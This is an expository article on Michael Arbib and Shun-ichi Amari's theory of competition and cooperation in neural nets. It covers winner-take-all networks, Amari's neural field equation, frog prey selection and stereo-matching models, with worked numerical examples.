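# Michael Arbib and Shun-ichi Amari on competition and cooperation in neural nets

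## What Arbib and Amari meant by cooperative computation

The brain theorist Michael Arbib used the term "cooperative computation" for computation by many parts that are active at the same time, raise and lower one another's activity, and settle on a result without a central controller. Arbib thought that brains perceive, choose and control movement this way, and from the mid-1970s he expected artificial intelligence researchers to adopt the idea too. He and the Japanese mathematical engineer Shun-ichi Amari expressed part of the idea in equations.

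Arbib came to the subject through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was born in England in 1940, went to school in Australia, and took his doctorate in 1963 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology under Norbert Wiener, who founded the field. As a student he also worked with Warren McCulloch, co-inventor of the artificial neural network. In 1970 he became founding chairman of the computer science department at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, where he stayed until 1986. Amari was born in Tokyo in 1936, studied mathematical engineering at the University of Tokyo, and made his career there. By the mid-1970s he had worked out much of the mathematics of randomly connected nets of neurons. He spent a sabbatical at the Center for Systems Neuroscience in Amherst, where Arbib worked, and their collaboration dates from those years.

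### Units, excitation and inhibition

A neuron is a cell that gathers signals from other cells and sends out pulses when those signals add up to enough. The models represent a neuron, or a group of neurons, as a unit with an internal level and an output. In *Dynamics of Pattern Formation in Lateral-Inhibition Type Neural Fields*, a paper from the sabbatical, Amari (1977) calls the internal level the potential. In his simplest case, a unit's output is 1 while its potential is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. He chose this all-or-nothing rule for convenience, and an output that rises more smoothly and then levels off gives the same kinds of behaviour.

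Each connection between units has a strength. A positive strength means excitation: activity in the sending unit raises the potential of the receiving one. A negative strength means inhibition, which lowers it. Amari wrote his equation for a continuous sheet of cells; for separate units its counterpart is

τ duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(uⱼ) + h + sᵢ

Here uᵢ is the potential of unit i, f turns a potential into an output, wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection from unit j to unit i, sᵢ is input from outside, and τ sets how quickly the potentials change. The resting level h is usually negative, so a unit that receives no input stays silent. Each potential drifts towards the sum of the resting level, the outside input and the input from active units.

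When every potential has reached its target, the network stops changing and is at equilibrium. The equilibrium is stable if the network returns to it after a small disturbance, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl is also at equilibrium, but a slight push makes it roll away. The modeller reads the network's answer from the units that are active once it has settled into a stable equilibrium.

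Two units are enough to show both competition and cooperation. In this example, each unit has a resting level of −1 and a threshold of 0, and excites the other with strength 2. If both are silent, each has a target of −1 and stays silent. If an outside input of 2 drives both across the threshold and then stops, each still receives 2 from the other. Its target is therefore −1 + 2 = 1, and the pair stays active without outside input. This is cooperation in Arbib and Amari's sense, in which activity in one part strengthens activity in another.

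If the two connections are changed from excitation to inhibition of the same strength, and both units receive a steady input of 2, either unit alone would settle at 1 and be active. They cannot both be active, because each would then have a target of −1 + 2 − 2 = −1. Whichever unit crosses the threshold first holds the other below it, without anything outside the pair comparing them and selecting a winner. This is competition, in which activity in one part suppresses activity in another.

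### What the term covers

Arbib used "cooperative computation" as shorthand for computation based on both cooperation and competition among "agents" that are active together, so the name is a little misleading. By "agents" he meant only active parts. Typically, the parts that fit one outcome strengthen each other and suppress the parts that fit a rival outcome.

In cooperative computation, the result is the state the network settles into as its units interact. This differs from running a program on several processors. When engineers split a weather forecast among a thousand processors, the program specifies which processor computes each piece and how to combine the pieces, and a single processor would produce the same forecast more slowly. Cooperative computation has no such combining step. It also doesn't depend on the hardware. A serial computer can simulate the network by computing each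 unit's state in turn, and the simulated network still has no controller.

A unit cooperates with another when it raises the other's potential through a positive connection. This differs from the everyday meaning of "cooperative". Two traders cooperate because each has something to gain, and either can back out, but a unit gains nothing and makes no agreement.

While a network of the kind above settles, its activity changes but its connection strengths stay fixed. Learning changes the strengths, so the same input may later lead to a different equilibrium. A network can do both, and many of the models that Arbib and Amari later collected do. Arbib (1976), published in *Artificial Intelligence* with "Cooperative Computation" in its subtitle, had already listed cooperative computation and learning separately. He predicted that AI, then preoccupied with how to represent knowledge, would pay increasing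 attention to both.

### Units, brain regions and schemas

In *Michael A. Arbib, The Metaphorical Brain 2*, a review of Arbib's 1989 book, Barnden (1998) found that Arbib applied the term "cooperative computation" at three scales. At the finest scale, the interacting parts are units in a neural network. At a coarse scale, they are whole modules of the brain. Most often, though, Arbib meant the interaction of schema instances.

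A schema is a functional unit for perceiving or doing something, such as recognising a tree or grasping a mug. Arbib describes schemas without saying which neurons carry them out. A schema instance is an active copy of a schema. Someone looking at two trees has two instances of the tree schema running, each holding information about its own tree.

Arbib's example is a picture of a rounded blob next to a narrower shape. The blob could be the foliage of a tree or a scoop of ice cream, so it activates an instance of each schema. The narrower shape likewise activates instances for a tree trunk and an ice-cream cone. The foliage and ice-cream instances compete because they are rival explanations of the same patch, while the foliage and trunk instances support each other. If the narrower shape has a texture like bark, the trunk instance gets stronger and strengthens the foliage instance, and the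 ice-cream instance weakens, although the blob itself has not changed.

Barnden thought the example too easy. A blob like that could equally be a cloud, a puff of cotton, mashed potato, a hairdo or a smudge on the window, and a system with a person's range of knowledge would have to quickly resolve competition among a very large number of instances. He wrote that existing networks might manage this, but that somebody had to demonstrate it. Arbib had essentially raised the same problem.

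Arbib warned against imagining a separate little network in the brain for each schema. His example was a small network that computes either of two logical functions depending on one of its input lines. A single unit can do this if it is active whenever at least two of its three input lines are. When the third line is inactive, the unit responds only if both of the others are active (logical AND); when the third line is active, it responds if either of the others is (logical OR). No part of the unit belongs to only one of the functions. In the same way, one brain region might serve many schemas, and one schema might involve several regions.

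This freedom makes schemas harder to analyse than units. One can prove things about the equilibria of the equation for units, but, as Barnden points out, Arbib offered no particular formalism for schemas, and readers have to gather from the examples what a schema is. Arbib's defence was that computer scientists work well with an equally loose general notion of "program". He also admitted that he had no account of how neural circuitry could run several instances of one schema at once, a gap that Barnden considers fundamental. At a workshop in 1993, Arbib suggested that in many cases an instance might be only a stored set of values, which the schema uses when its turn comes. On that view, the two trees would no longer be two active parts that could interact. So a theorem about competing units does not carry over to competing schemas unless someone shows how the units make up the schemas. In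 *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)* (2025), Arbib still asks researchers to study structures such as brain regions together with functions such as schemas, to connect neural circuits with behaviour.

### The models behind the principle

The principle grew out of existing models. Amari attributes it to work that Arbib published in 1976, and adds that Montalvo had shown it operating in three models. Montalvo's *Consensus versus competition in neural networks* (1975) compared Didday's model of how a frog picks one fly to snap at, Dev's model of how the brain judges depth from two eyes, and a model by Kilmer, McCulloch and Blum of how the brainstem commits an animal to one kind of behaviour.

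The Kilmer model concerns the reticular formation, the core of the brainstem. In *The Command and Control System of the Vertebrates*, McCulloch and Kilmer describe it as a string of similar modules, with connections between both neighbouring and distant modules. They propose that it puts the whole animal into one mode, such as sleeping, fighting or fleeing. McCulloch counted about 25 such modes, each excluding the others. Each module samples some of the senses, estimates how well each mode fits the situation, and revises its estimates using signals from other modules. A module's estimates must add up to one, so raising the estimate for fleeing lowers the total for the other modes. A high estimate for fleeing in one module also raises the estimate for fleeing in the modules linked to it. The animal commits to a mode once a large majority of modules favour it. No module is permanently in charge.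 McCulloch and Kilmer used the term "redundancy of potential command" for this arrangement, in which authority belongs to whichever modules have the information that matters.

Decades later, Humphries, Gurney and Prescott (2005) tested the model in *Is there an integrative center in the vertebrate brain-stem*. They rebuilt Kilmer's 1997 revision, with twelve modules and four modes. Kilmer had stated that it would always settle within 30 steps, but on random inputs it failed to do so in 1,501 of 10,000 runs, about 15%.

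Humphries and colleagues then let the model choose the actions of a small robot, which had to find and stop on coloured tiles to recharge. A robot that never recharged would last 500 seconds. In simulation, the robot lasted little longer than that under the model, no better than when its actions were chosen at random, whereas a simple rule that always took the most urgent action averaged 18,972 seconds. The model reached an equilibrium every time on the robot's inputs, but those equilibria made the robot recharge too seldom and too briefly. Much depended on which senses fed which modules. The model as Kilmer specified it redraws those connections at random for every decision. When Humphries and colleagues drew them once and kept them fixed, one of five such versions averaged 2,937 seconds, and an automated search then found a class of wirings with long survival times. The design can therefore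 work, but only with the right connections, which the general principle does not specify.

The reticular formation also shows that whether a system has a central controller depends on where one looks. No module inside it commands the others, but to the rest of the brain it is a central device for choosing what to do. Humphries and colleagues favour central devices because they need less wiring. If n candidate actions all inhibit one another directly, they need n(n − 1) links, whereas connecting each to and from a shared selector takes only 2n. For McCulloch's 25 modes, that is 600 links versus 50.

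Montalvo's comparison is limited evidence for a general principle of the brain. It established that three models shared a design, but not that the brain shares it. The models were also chosen from a narrow range, and Arbib, who drew the general lesson, had worked with members of McCulloch's circle of co-authors, including McCulloch himself.

 The models were therefore not wholly independent of the theorist who generalised from them.

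### The joint publications

At the end of the introduction to his 1977 paper, Amari wrote that his field equations were meant to provide a mathematical basis for competition and cooperation, and that a paper with Arbib, then in press, would analyse Montalvo's three models explicitly. That paper, their joint chapter of 1977, contains the network for choosing one input among several that Arbib presented again, with its mathematics, in his 1989 book.

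Five years later, the two men brought together brain theorists, neurophysiologists, mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists at a seminar in Kyoto on February 15–19, 1982. The US National Science Foundation and the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science funded it. Amari and Arbib (1982) published the proceedings as *Competition and Cooperation in Neural Nets*. The volume opens with a perspective by Amari, then covers, in order, equations for spreading activity, single neurons, oscillating networks, the development of the visual system and the control of movement. The editors say 23 papers were presented at the seminar, and the table of contents lists 25.

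In their preface, Amari and Arbib observed that experiments on the brain had multiplied over the previous decade while theory had lagged, at least for sizeable networks. Researchers working fairly independently on pattern recognition, motor control and self-organisation turned out to be using common methods. The editors also wrote that interaction of the competition-and-cooperation type "plays a fundamental role in parallel information processing in the brain".

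The contents only partly support this. Seven of the 25 papers deal with single neurons or random effects in them, and only three titles mention competition or cooperation. But other papers also describe systems in which units compete to respond to an input, including Teuvo Kohonen's on self-organising feature maps and Kunihiko Fukushima and Sei Miyake's on the neocognitron, a network for recognising visual patterns. The volume shows most clearly that theorists in several fields had found the same kind of mechanism useful. It was up to the experimenters, a minority of the contributors, to find out whether brains rely on it.

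A second seminar under the same name met on May 18–22, 1987, at the University of Southern California, Arbib's new university. It is recorded in *Dynamic Interactions in Neural Networks: Models and Data* (Arbib and Amari, 1989), which has an introduction and fifteen further chapters on learning, vision and the control of movement. Neural networks had come back into fashion by then. The book covers data as well as models, with chapters on attention and working memory in monkeys and several on the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. Competition and cooperation were no longer in the book's title, and the preface is more cautious than the one from Kyoto. Arbib and Amari wrote of scientists who "seek to find common principles" for understanding brains and designing artificial networks, whereas seven years earlier they had named the principle and called it fundamental.

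## Competition: how a network chooses one option without a central chooser

A frog snaps at a fly by turning to face it, lunging and shooting out its tongue. In 1968 David Ingle found that a fly-like object triggers a snap only inside a limited zone around the frog's head. In a larger zone around that one, the frog only turns towards the object, and beyond that it does not react. Arbib (2003) writes in *Rana computatrix to human language* that a frog with two flies in the snapping zone, each lively enough to trigger a snap by itself, either snaps at one of them, does not snap at all, or snaps at the space between them, as if at an "average fly".

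In 1976, Richard Didday modelled this choice in the frog's optic tectum, the part of the midbrain that receives most of the frog's visual input and arranges it as a map of the surroundings. One layer of his model signals how food-like the stimulus at each position is, and a second layer passes these signals on towards the muscles. Each position in the second layer has an inhibitory cell that suppresses it more strongly as the total activity at the other positions increases. A strong signal therefore suppresses weak ones more than they suppress it, and it recovers as they fade. Once a position has won, this inhibition would also suppress the signal from a fly that arrives later, so Didday added cells that detect a sudden rise in the signal at their position and lift the inhibition there.

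### The network of Amari and Arbib

Amari and Arbib's 1977 chapter analysed a simpler variant, in which one inhibitory unit serves all the positions. Arbib regards both versions as prototypes of the winner-take-all network, which under ideal circumstances suppresses all but one of its inputs. Weitzenfeld (2001), in *NSL Lenguaje de Simulación de Redes Neuronales*, prints the variant's equations under the name "Maximum Selector" and cites both Didday and the 1977 chapter. With convenient numbers filled in, they are

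duᵢ/dt = −uᵢ + f(uᵢ) − g(v) − 0.1 + sᵢ

0.1 dv/dt = −v + Σⱼ f(uⱼ) − 0.5

Each position has a unit with potential uᵢ and input sᵢ, which represents how attractive the fly at that position is. The function f is Amari's all-or-nothing rule with a threshold of zero, and an active unit outputs 1, which feeds back to excite it. The inhibitory unit, with potential v, sums the outputs of all the other units and sends each of them the same inhibition, g(v), which equals v when v is positive and 0 otherwise. The factor of 0.1 makes the inhibitory unit react ten times as fast as the others. Weitzenfeld's version has adjustable connection strengths, all set to 1 here, and two adjustable constants, h_u and h_v, set here to 0.1 and 0.5.

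The inhibitory unit is central in that it supplies all the inhibition, but it does not choose the option. It receives only the number of active units, not which ones they are or how strong their inputs are, and it inhibits them all equally.

### A worked example

Suppose n units are active, where n is at least 1. The inhibitory unit settles at n − 0.5. An active unit then has a target of 1 − (n − 0.5) − 0.1 + s, or s + 1.4 − n, and it stays active only if this is above zero. A silent unit lacks the 1 from its own output, so its target is s + 0.4 − n, and it stays silent only if this is zero or less.

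When one unit is active, it stays active as long as its input is above −0.4, and the others stay inactive as long as their inputs are no higher than 0.6. When two units are active, each stays active only if its input is above 0.6.

These conditions show which outcomes are possible, but the starting state can determine which one occurs. With inputs of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, any of the three units could be a stable winner. If the network starts at rest, with every uᵢ at −0.1 and v at −0.5, the first unit becomes active before the others. Until then, each potential follows s(1 − e⁻ᵗ) − 0.1, so the three would cross zero at times 0.22, 0.41 and 0.69. Once the first unit crosses, the inhibitory unit's potential starts to rise, and inhibition begins when it passes zero at 0.29. The second unit's potential reaches only about −0.02 before it falls. The first unit settles at 0.9 and the others at −0.3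 and −0.4.

The competition takes longer when the inputs are closer in strength. If the second input is 0.45, its unit's potential crosses zero before the inhibition begins, and both units are active for a while. Neither can stay active while the other is, since both inputs are below 0.6. The second unit has the lower potential and switches off first, which reduces the inhibition in time for the first unit to stay active. If both inputs are exactly 0.5, the units switch on and off together until a small disturbance favours one of them.

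Suppose that the first unit has won and the inputs then change to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The second fly is now more attractive than the first, but its unit has a target of 0.5 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.1 and stays silent. The first unit's target is 0.3 + 1.4 − 1 = 0.7, so it remains the winner. If the same inputs had been applied from rest, the second unit would have won. This dependence on the network's earlier state is called hysteresis.

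Raising the second input to 0.7 makes the second unit replace the first as the winner. The second unit's target rises to 0.1, and it becomes active. With both units active, the inhibition rises towards 1.5, which gives the first unit a target of −0.3 and the second 0.1. The first unit becomes inactive, the inhibition drops back to 0.5, and the second unit settles at 1.1.

If all inputs are below 0.1 and the network starts from rest, every unit's target is below zero and no unit wins. If the inputs are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2, the first two units cross zero before the inhibition begins, and they stay above zero once it does because their inputs are both above 0.6.

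| Starting state | Inputs | Final potentials | Active units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.9, −0.3, −0.4 | First |
| First unit active | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, −0.1, −0.4 | First |
| First unit active | 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 | −0.3, 1.1, −0.4 | Second |
| Rest | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 | None |
| Rest | 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.1, −1.4 | First and second |
| First unit active | 0, 0, 0 | 0.4, −0.6, −0.6 | First |

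The last row is awkward for a model of a frog, because the winner stays active after its fly has gone. Its own output of 1 outweighs the inhibition of 0.5 and the constant 0.1. This happens whenever h_v is larger than h_u. A challenger always needs an input above 1 + h_u − h_v. In this design, lowering h_v enough to silence the winner when its fly disappears therefore also makes it harder for a new fly to take over. Setting h_v to 0, for example, silences the winner but raises the input a challenger needs from 0.6 to 1.1.

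### Which frog responses the network reproduces

The network reproduces the first of the frog's three reactions, a snap at one of two flies. It also explains why a frog might stick with a fly that is no longer the better one.

Ingle's frogs sometimes failed to snap at either of two flies, even when each fly alone would have triggered a snap. The network does not reproduce this failure. It stays silent only if no input exceeds 0.1, which means that neither fly would have triggered a snap alone.

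When two flies both provide strong input, the network settles with two units active, and what the frog does next depends on how its motor system responds to them. A motor system that averaged their positions would aim the snap at the gap between the flies. The same state could also explain a frog that does nothing. An input of 0.8 on its own would leave its unit at a potential of 1.2, but a rival input of 0.7 lowers that to 0.2. If the muscles needed a potential of, say, 0.5 to respond, the frog would snap at neither fly. Both explanations add a stage that the equations lack, and they can't both hold for the same state, so the network alone does not predict whether the frog will snap between the flies or do nothing.

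### Conditions for a single winner

Two winners appeared in the example because both inputs were strong compared with the inhibition. Stronger inhibition can leave only one winner, but it can also make the network pick the wrong one. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Invariance of Competition Outcomes in Hypergraph Competitive Dynamics*, show this for equations that ecologists first used for competing species. In these equations, k is how strongly units inhibit one another relative to how strongly each inhibits itself. When k is below 1, one or several units win. When k is above 1, only one can win, though it need not be the one with the largest input. Zhao and colleagues prove that when k is exactly 1 and one input is larger than all the others, the unit with that input wins as long as every unit starts with some activity.

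They also simulated ten units. The seventh had the largest input, 8, and the sixth had an input of 7.18 but started with more than three times as much activity. With k at 1, the seventh unit won. With k at 1.5, the sixth unit's higher initial activity allowed it to suppress the seventh permanently. With k at 0.5 there were several winners, and at 0.01 all ten units stayed active.

A brain would have difficulty keeping k at exactly 1, but it does not need to when the inputs differ clearly. Under Zhao and colleagues' stability condition, the seventh unit can win alone for any k from about 0.91 up to 1. This range narrows as the two largest inputs get closer.

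Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, studied a network much closer to Amari and Arbib's, with two self-exciting units and one inhibitory unit. The outputs rise in a straight line from 0 to 1 instead of jumping. Betteti and colleagues consider inputs that differ by at least 2δ, where δ is the network's precision, and derive two conditions for a state with one winner:

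- the winner's self-excitation, minus the inhibition it receives, plus δ, is at least 1;
- the excitation of the inhibitory unit exceeds that unit's inhibition of itself by at least 1.

If the self-excitation is also below 1, the network has only one equilibrium and reaches it from any starting state, which rules out hysteresis. But the conditions together force the inhibition to be weaker than δ. In their equations, a losing unit stays silent only if its input is no greater than the inhibition. Such a network can distinguish a weak input from a strong one regardless of its earlier state, but two strong inputs can both win, even if they differ by 2δ.

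Hysteresis is a fault in some tasks but not in others. A frog that switched targets with every flicker would catch little prey. *"More Is Different" in Neural Circuits* (2026) describes a two-population model in which self-excitation exactly matches the threshold. A population then needs strong drive to become active, but afterwards it can stay active despite competition from the other population.

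Rutishauser, Douglas and Slotine (2011), in *Collective stability of networks of winner-take-all circuits*, used this persistence as memory. They connected two winner-take-all networks so that the current winner stays active without input, and added a third that switches the winner when a particular signal arrives while a particular unit is active. These three networks are enough to build a simple machine that moves between states according to its inputs. The units have no upper limit on activity, because real neurons do not usually reach theirs, so inhibition has to keep excitation from growing without limit. Rutishauser and colleagues derived limits on connection strengths that ensure networks that are stable separately remain stable when joined.

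The single inhibitory unit in the worked example sends 0.5 when one unit is active, which suppresses the losers, and 1.5 when two are active, which breaks the tie. An inhibitory neuron that can only fire or stay silent cannot vary its output this way. Research & Development World, a trade magazine, reported that in a model whose neurons fire with a probability that depends on their input, one inhibitory neuron cannot produce a single winner, but two can. One sends strong inhibition when more than one output neuron fires, and the other sends much weaker inhibition as long as any output neuron fires.

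### Speed, noise and delay

All the units in a winner-take-all network compete at once, so the network might choose among many options much faster than a procedure that inspects them one by one. Birgit Kriener, Rishidev Chaudhuri and Ila Fiete tested this in *Robust parallel decision-making in neural circuits with nonlinear inhibition* (2020). When the inputs are noisy, each option needs repeated sampling, and the best serial procedure takes time proportional to about N log N for N options. A perfect parallel method would be N times faster, taking time proportional to about log N.

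Conventional winner-take-all networks missed this target, and with noise and many options they failed to produce a winner at all. They failed because each weakly active unit contributes a little inhibition, and with enough of these units the total suppresses even the strongest one. Kriener and colleagues changed the network so that weakly active units contribute no inhibition. It then reached the log N target without retuning as the number of options grew. Its decision times also followed Hick's law, the finding that people's reaction times grow with the logarithm of the number of alternatives.

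So parallel operation brought the speed only when combined with a particular rule about which units may inhibit others. Amari and Arbib's network partly follows this rule, because units below the threshold contribute no inhibition. But a unit that noise pushes just over the threshold inhibits as strongly as the winner does.

Inhibition also takes time to arrive. If the inhibitory unit in the worked example is as slow as the others, the second unit crosses zero along with the first, and both stay active until about time 3.3. Then the second becomes inactive and the first wins as before.

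Brandt and Wessel (2007), in *Winner-take-all selection in a neural system with delayed feedback*, found much the same in a larger model where every signal arrives after a true delay. They modelled the bird's optic tectum and two neighbouring groups of cells, the Ipc and the Imc. The Ipc sends signals back to the exact place in the tectum its input came from, while the Imc sends signals over a wide area of both the tectum and the Ipc. The model has 200 tectal units, and its input has five peaks of different heights.

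With local excitation from the Ipc and widespread inhibition from the Imc, the network drove the units at the highest peak to full activity and suppressed the weakest ones. Its selection was coarse because the units at the second-highest peak also stayed active. A delay of twice the units' time constant slowed the network but otherwise made little difference.

Brandt and Wessel also tried the reverse arrangement, with widespread excitation and local inhibition, because some recordings had pointed that way. Without a delay, the network did not select anything, since the contrast between its units was nearly the same as the contrast between their inputs. With the delay, it oscillated. The contrast peaked at about twice that of the inputs, but was lower than that of the inputs before and after each peak. Brandt and Wessel suggest that a temporary winner may be useful, since attention has to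 move on after settling on something. In a frog about to snap, though, the result would depend heavily on when the muscles responded to the network's output.

### What recordings from animal brains show

Chemical evidence favoured the first arrangement in birds. The Imc cells use GABA, which usually inhibits, and the Ipc cells appear to use acetylcholine, which often excites. In *A shared inhibitory circuit for both exogenous and endogenous control of stimulus selection* (2013), Shreesh Mysore and Eric Knudsen reported stronger evidence from barn owls. When they temporarily silenced part of the Imc, the competition between stimuli in the tectum disappeared. The Imc cells normally suppress responses to rival stimuli across the whole map of space. This circuit resembles Amari and Arbib's design, in which competing units suppress one another through shared inhibition.

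The match is worse in another respect. In *Signaling of the strongest stimulus in the owl optic tectum* (2011), Mysore, Ali Asadollahi and Knudsen described tectal neurons whose activity rises abruptly when the stimulus in their part of space becomes the strongest one. These neurons respond to relative strength, but in the worked example a challenger has to exceed 0.6 whether the current winner's input is 0.1 or 0.5, because the winner's output is 1 in both cases. A network with graded outputs could avoid this because a stronger winner would cause more inhibition.

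Owls provide unusually direct evidence. Researchers have studied selection in many other animals, from fly larvae that either roll or turn to monkeys that choose between two reaching movements. But Mysore and Kothari concluded in their review, *Mechanisms of competitive selection*, that little is known about how neural circuits carry it out. Part of the difficulty is that different models fit the same recordings. In accumulation models, evidence for each option builds up until one reaches a threshold, and these models also account well for how long a choice takes. Mysore and Kothari consider them largely equivalent to winner-take-all models. The worked example shows why, since its units race from rest to a threshold and the first to cross it usually wins.

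Recordings that fit a winner-take-all model therefore do not show that the brain contains Amari and Arbib's circuit. Experimenters have to interfere with the connections to find out, as Mysore and Knudsen did. For this purpose, Mysore and Kothari divide selection into six computations, including comparing the options, drawing a sharp boundary between winner and losers, moving that boundary as the options change, and delivering a single output. Amari and Arbib's network draws a sharp boundary, but with the numbers used here, it does not move it, and it delivers a single output only while no more than one input exceeds 0.6.

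## Cooperation: how neighbouring cells support one another

In the winner-take-all network, each unit excites only itself, and it doesn't matter which units are neighbours. It should matter in a map like the frog's tectum, where a single fly can activate a whole patch of neighbouring cells. Amari's neural field accounts for this by having cells excite those close to them and inhibit those farther away, so that near neighbours cooperate and more distant cells compete.

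### The field equation

The simplest field is a line of cells packed so densely that position, x, is continuous:

τ ∂u(x,t)/∂t = −u(x,t) + ∫ w(x − y) f[u(y,t)] dy + h + s(x,t)

This is the equation for separate units with the sum replaced by an integral. The strength of the connection from cells at y to cells at x is w(x − y). It depends only on the distance between them, so it is the same in both directions and everywhere along the line. A single layer represents both excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and signals travel instantly.

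With all-or-nothing outputs, the integral adds up the connection strengths from the active cells. A running total of those strengths is therefore useful:

W(x) = ∫₀ˣ w(y) dy

W rises over the distances at which cells excite each other and falls over those at which they inhibit.

Suppose the cells between 0 and a are active and there is no outside input. A cell at the edge of this region receives signals from active cells at every distance from 0 to a, which add up to W(a). At equilibrium its potential is W(a) + h. But the edge is where the potential crosses the threshold, which is zero, so the width a of a local excitation must satisfy

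W(a) + h = 0

The same sum shows whether the width is stable. If W(a) + h is positive, cells at the edge are on their way above the threshold and the region widens. If it is negative, the region narrows. Amari's equation for the width is

da/dt = (1/τ)(1/c₁ + 1/c₂)[W(a) + h]

where c₁ and c₂ are the steepness of the potential at the two edges. Where W is falling, a region that is slightly too wide shrinks back and one that is slightly too narrow grows back, so the equilibrium is stable. Where W is rising, any small error gets larger.

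The argument replaces a field of potentials with the movement of two edges. It relies on the all-or-nothing output. In *Heaviside World*, Amari later named this simplified setting after the step function.

### A worked example

Suppose the connection strength is 1 up to distance 1, −0.5 from 1 to 4, and 0 beyond. Then W(x) equals x up to 1, falls as 1.5 − 0.5x until x is 4, and stays at −0.5 after that. With h = −0.5, a local excitation of width a must satisfy W(a) = 0.5, so its width is either 0.5 or 2.

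| Starting width | W(a) | W(a) + h | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.1 | Shrinks and dies out |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Unstable equilibrium |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Widens to 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Stable equilibrium |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | Narrows to 2 |

None of these sums includes an outside input, so if a stimulus activates a stretch wider than 0.5, the excitation stays after the stimulus stops, as the winner did in the frog model. In a field, this persistence can serve as a memory of where something was. It preserves only position, since stimuli of width 1 and width 3 both leave an excitation of width 2.

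The excitation is stable in width but not in position. All places on the line are alike, so if something shifts the excitation sideways, it stays at the new place. This lets the field store any position, but noise can also corrupt the stored position.

Whether the field can hold a memory depends on the level h, which includes the average input to the field. In the example, if h is below −1, no width satisfies the equation and every excitation dies out. If h is between 0 and 1, the field cannot stay silent and forms a repeating pattern of active and silent stretches. Above 1, the whole field becomes active. Another part of the brain could thus erase the stored position by briefly lowering h.

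With inhibition weakened from −0.5 to −0.2, W levels off at 0.4. If h is −0.3, an excited region can keep a constant width only at 0.3, and this equilibrium is unstable. A narrower region dies out, and a wider one spreads without limit.

### How excitations move and interact

When the input is uneven, a local excitation moves towards the stronger input, because the edge with more input advances while the other retreats. In the first example, if the input rises by 0.01 per unit of distance, the leading edge receives 0.02 more than the trailing one. By Amari's formula, the excitation then takes about 150 time constants (150τ) to move one unit.

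In Amari's analysis, the excitation stops wherever its two edges receive equal input at a peak. It passes over peaks narrower than itself but can settle on a broad peak while a higher one lies elsewhere, so an excitation that starts in the wrong place may never reach the strongest input. This result is weaker than Amari's summary, which says that the excitation moves until it reaches the maximum of the input.

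Two excitations act on each other in the same way, because each provides input to the other. If two excitations of width 2 are separated by a gap of 0.2, each receives +0.2 at its near edge and −0.9 at its far edge, so they move together and merge. The merged excitation settles at width 2, and the field keeps no trace that there were two. With a gap of 3, each receives −0.5 at its near edge and nothing at its far edge, so they move apart. Once the gap exceeds 4, no connection spans it and both can persist.

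### Matching the views of two eyes

Stereopsis, the perception of depth from two eyes, needs cooperation as well as competition. The eyes see a scene from slightly different places, so an object's image falls at a different position in each. The difference, called disparity, depends on how far away the object is. Before the brain can use disparity, it has to match points in one image with points in the other.

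The vision researcher Béla Julesz isolated this problem with random-dot stereograms, pairs of images that look like random dots to each eye alone but show shapes at different depths when viewed together. The shapes cannot help with the matching, because neither image contains them. With four dots in a row in each image, there are 16 possible pairs, and 12 of them are false.

Dev's 1975 model, one of the three that Montalvo compared, has a unit for each combination of place and disparity. Units for different disparities at the same place inhibit one another, because a place normally has only one depth. Units for the same disparity at neighbouring places excite one another, because neighbouring places usually belong to the same surface.

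A small example shows why this works. Suppose the left image has dots at positions 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the right image has the same dots shifted by one, at 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8. The network considers shifts of 0, 1 and 2. Each unit represents one left-image position and one shift, and takes part only if the left image has a dot at that position and the right image has a dot at that position plus the shift. In this simplified version, a unit starts with 1 for its own match, gains 1 for each match with the same shift up to two positions away, and loses 1 for each match with a different shift at its own left-image position. It stays active if the total is above zero.

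| Dot in left image | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift 0 | no match | 0 | no match | 0 | no match |
| Shift 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shift 2 | 0 | no match | 0 | no match | no match |

All five correct matches survive and the four false ones switch off. Competition alone could not have done this, because at dots 1, 2, 4 and 5 a true match competes with a false one that has equally good evidence, and only support from neighbouring cells favours the true match.

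Amari and Arbib treated such a network as a field and analysed its equilibria, work that Arbib still cites as an early use of dynamic fields. Amari had sketched the plan in the paper that preceded their chapter. A wide enough excitation should spread without limit across positions, while the field should form a repeating pattern across disparities, where activity could not die out. A patch of one depth would then spread over the surface until it met a patch of another depth. The inhibition would also have to cover the full range of disparities, or two depths might remain active at the same place. Amari added that the idea needed more detailed work.

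### Marr and Poggio's version

David Marr and Tomaso Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, arrived at a similar network from the opposite direction, by first asking what any correct method would have to assume about the physical world. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, so each item in an image should have at most one disparity. Matter forms objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth, so disparity should vary smoothly almost everywhere. They called these rules uniqueness and continuity, and built a network whose stable states obey both.

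Each unit stands for a position (x, y) and a disparity d, and its state C is 0 or 1. At every step the network computes

new C = σ(Σ_S C − ε Σ_O C + C⁰)

The first sum counts active units in a small disc around the unit with the same disparity. The second counts active units on the same line of sight from either eye. C⁰ is 1 if the images originally matched there, and σ is a threshold function. Marr and Poggio used an inhibition constant ε of 2, a threshold of 3 and a disc five units across. A match with six supporters and one rival scores 1 + 6 − 2 = 5 and stays active, while one with three supporters and two rivals scores 0 and switches off. A unit with no initial match but six supporters and no rivals scores 6 and becomes active, so the network also fills in surfaces between dots.

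A network with seven disparity layers took 14 steps to recover a stack of surfaces shaped like an upside-down wedding cake from a stereogram in which half the squares were filled. It also worked at densities below 10%, though more slowly. At 5% it still found a raised square, once Marr and Poggio let the threshold adjust to the overall level of activity.

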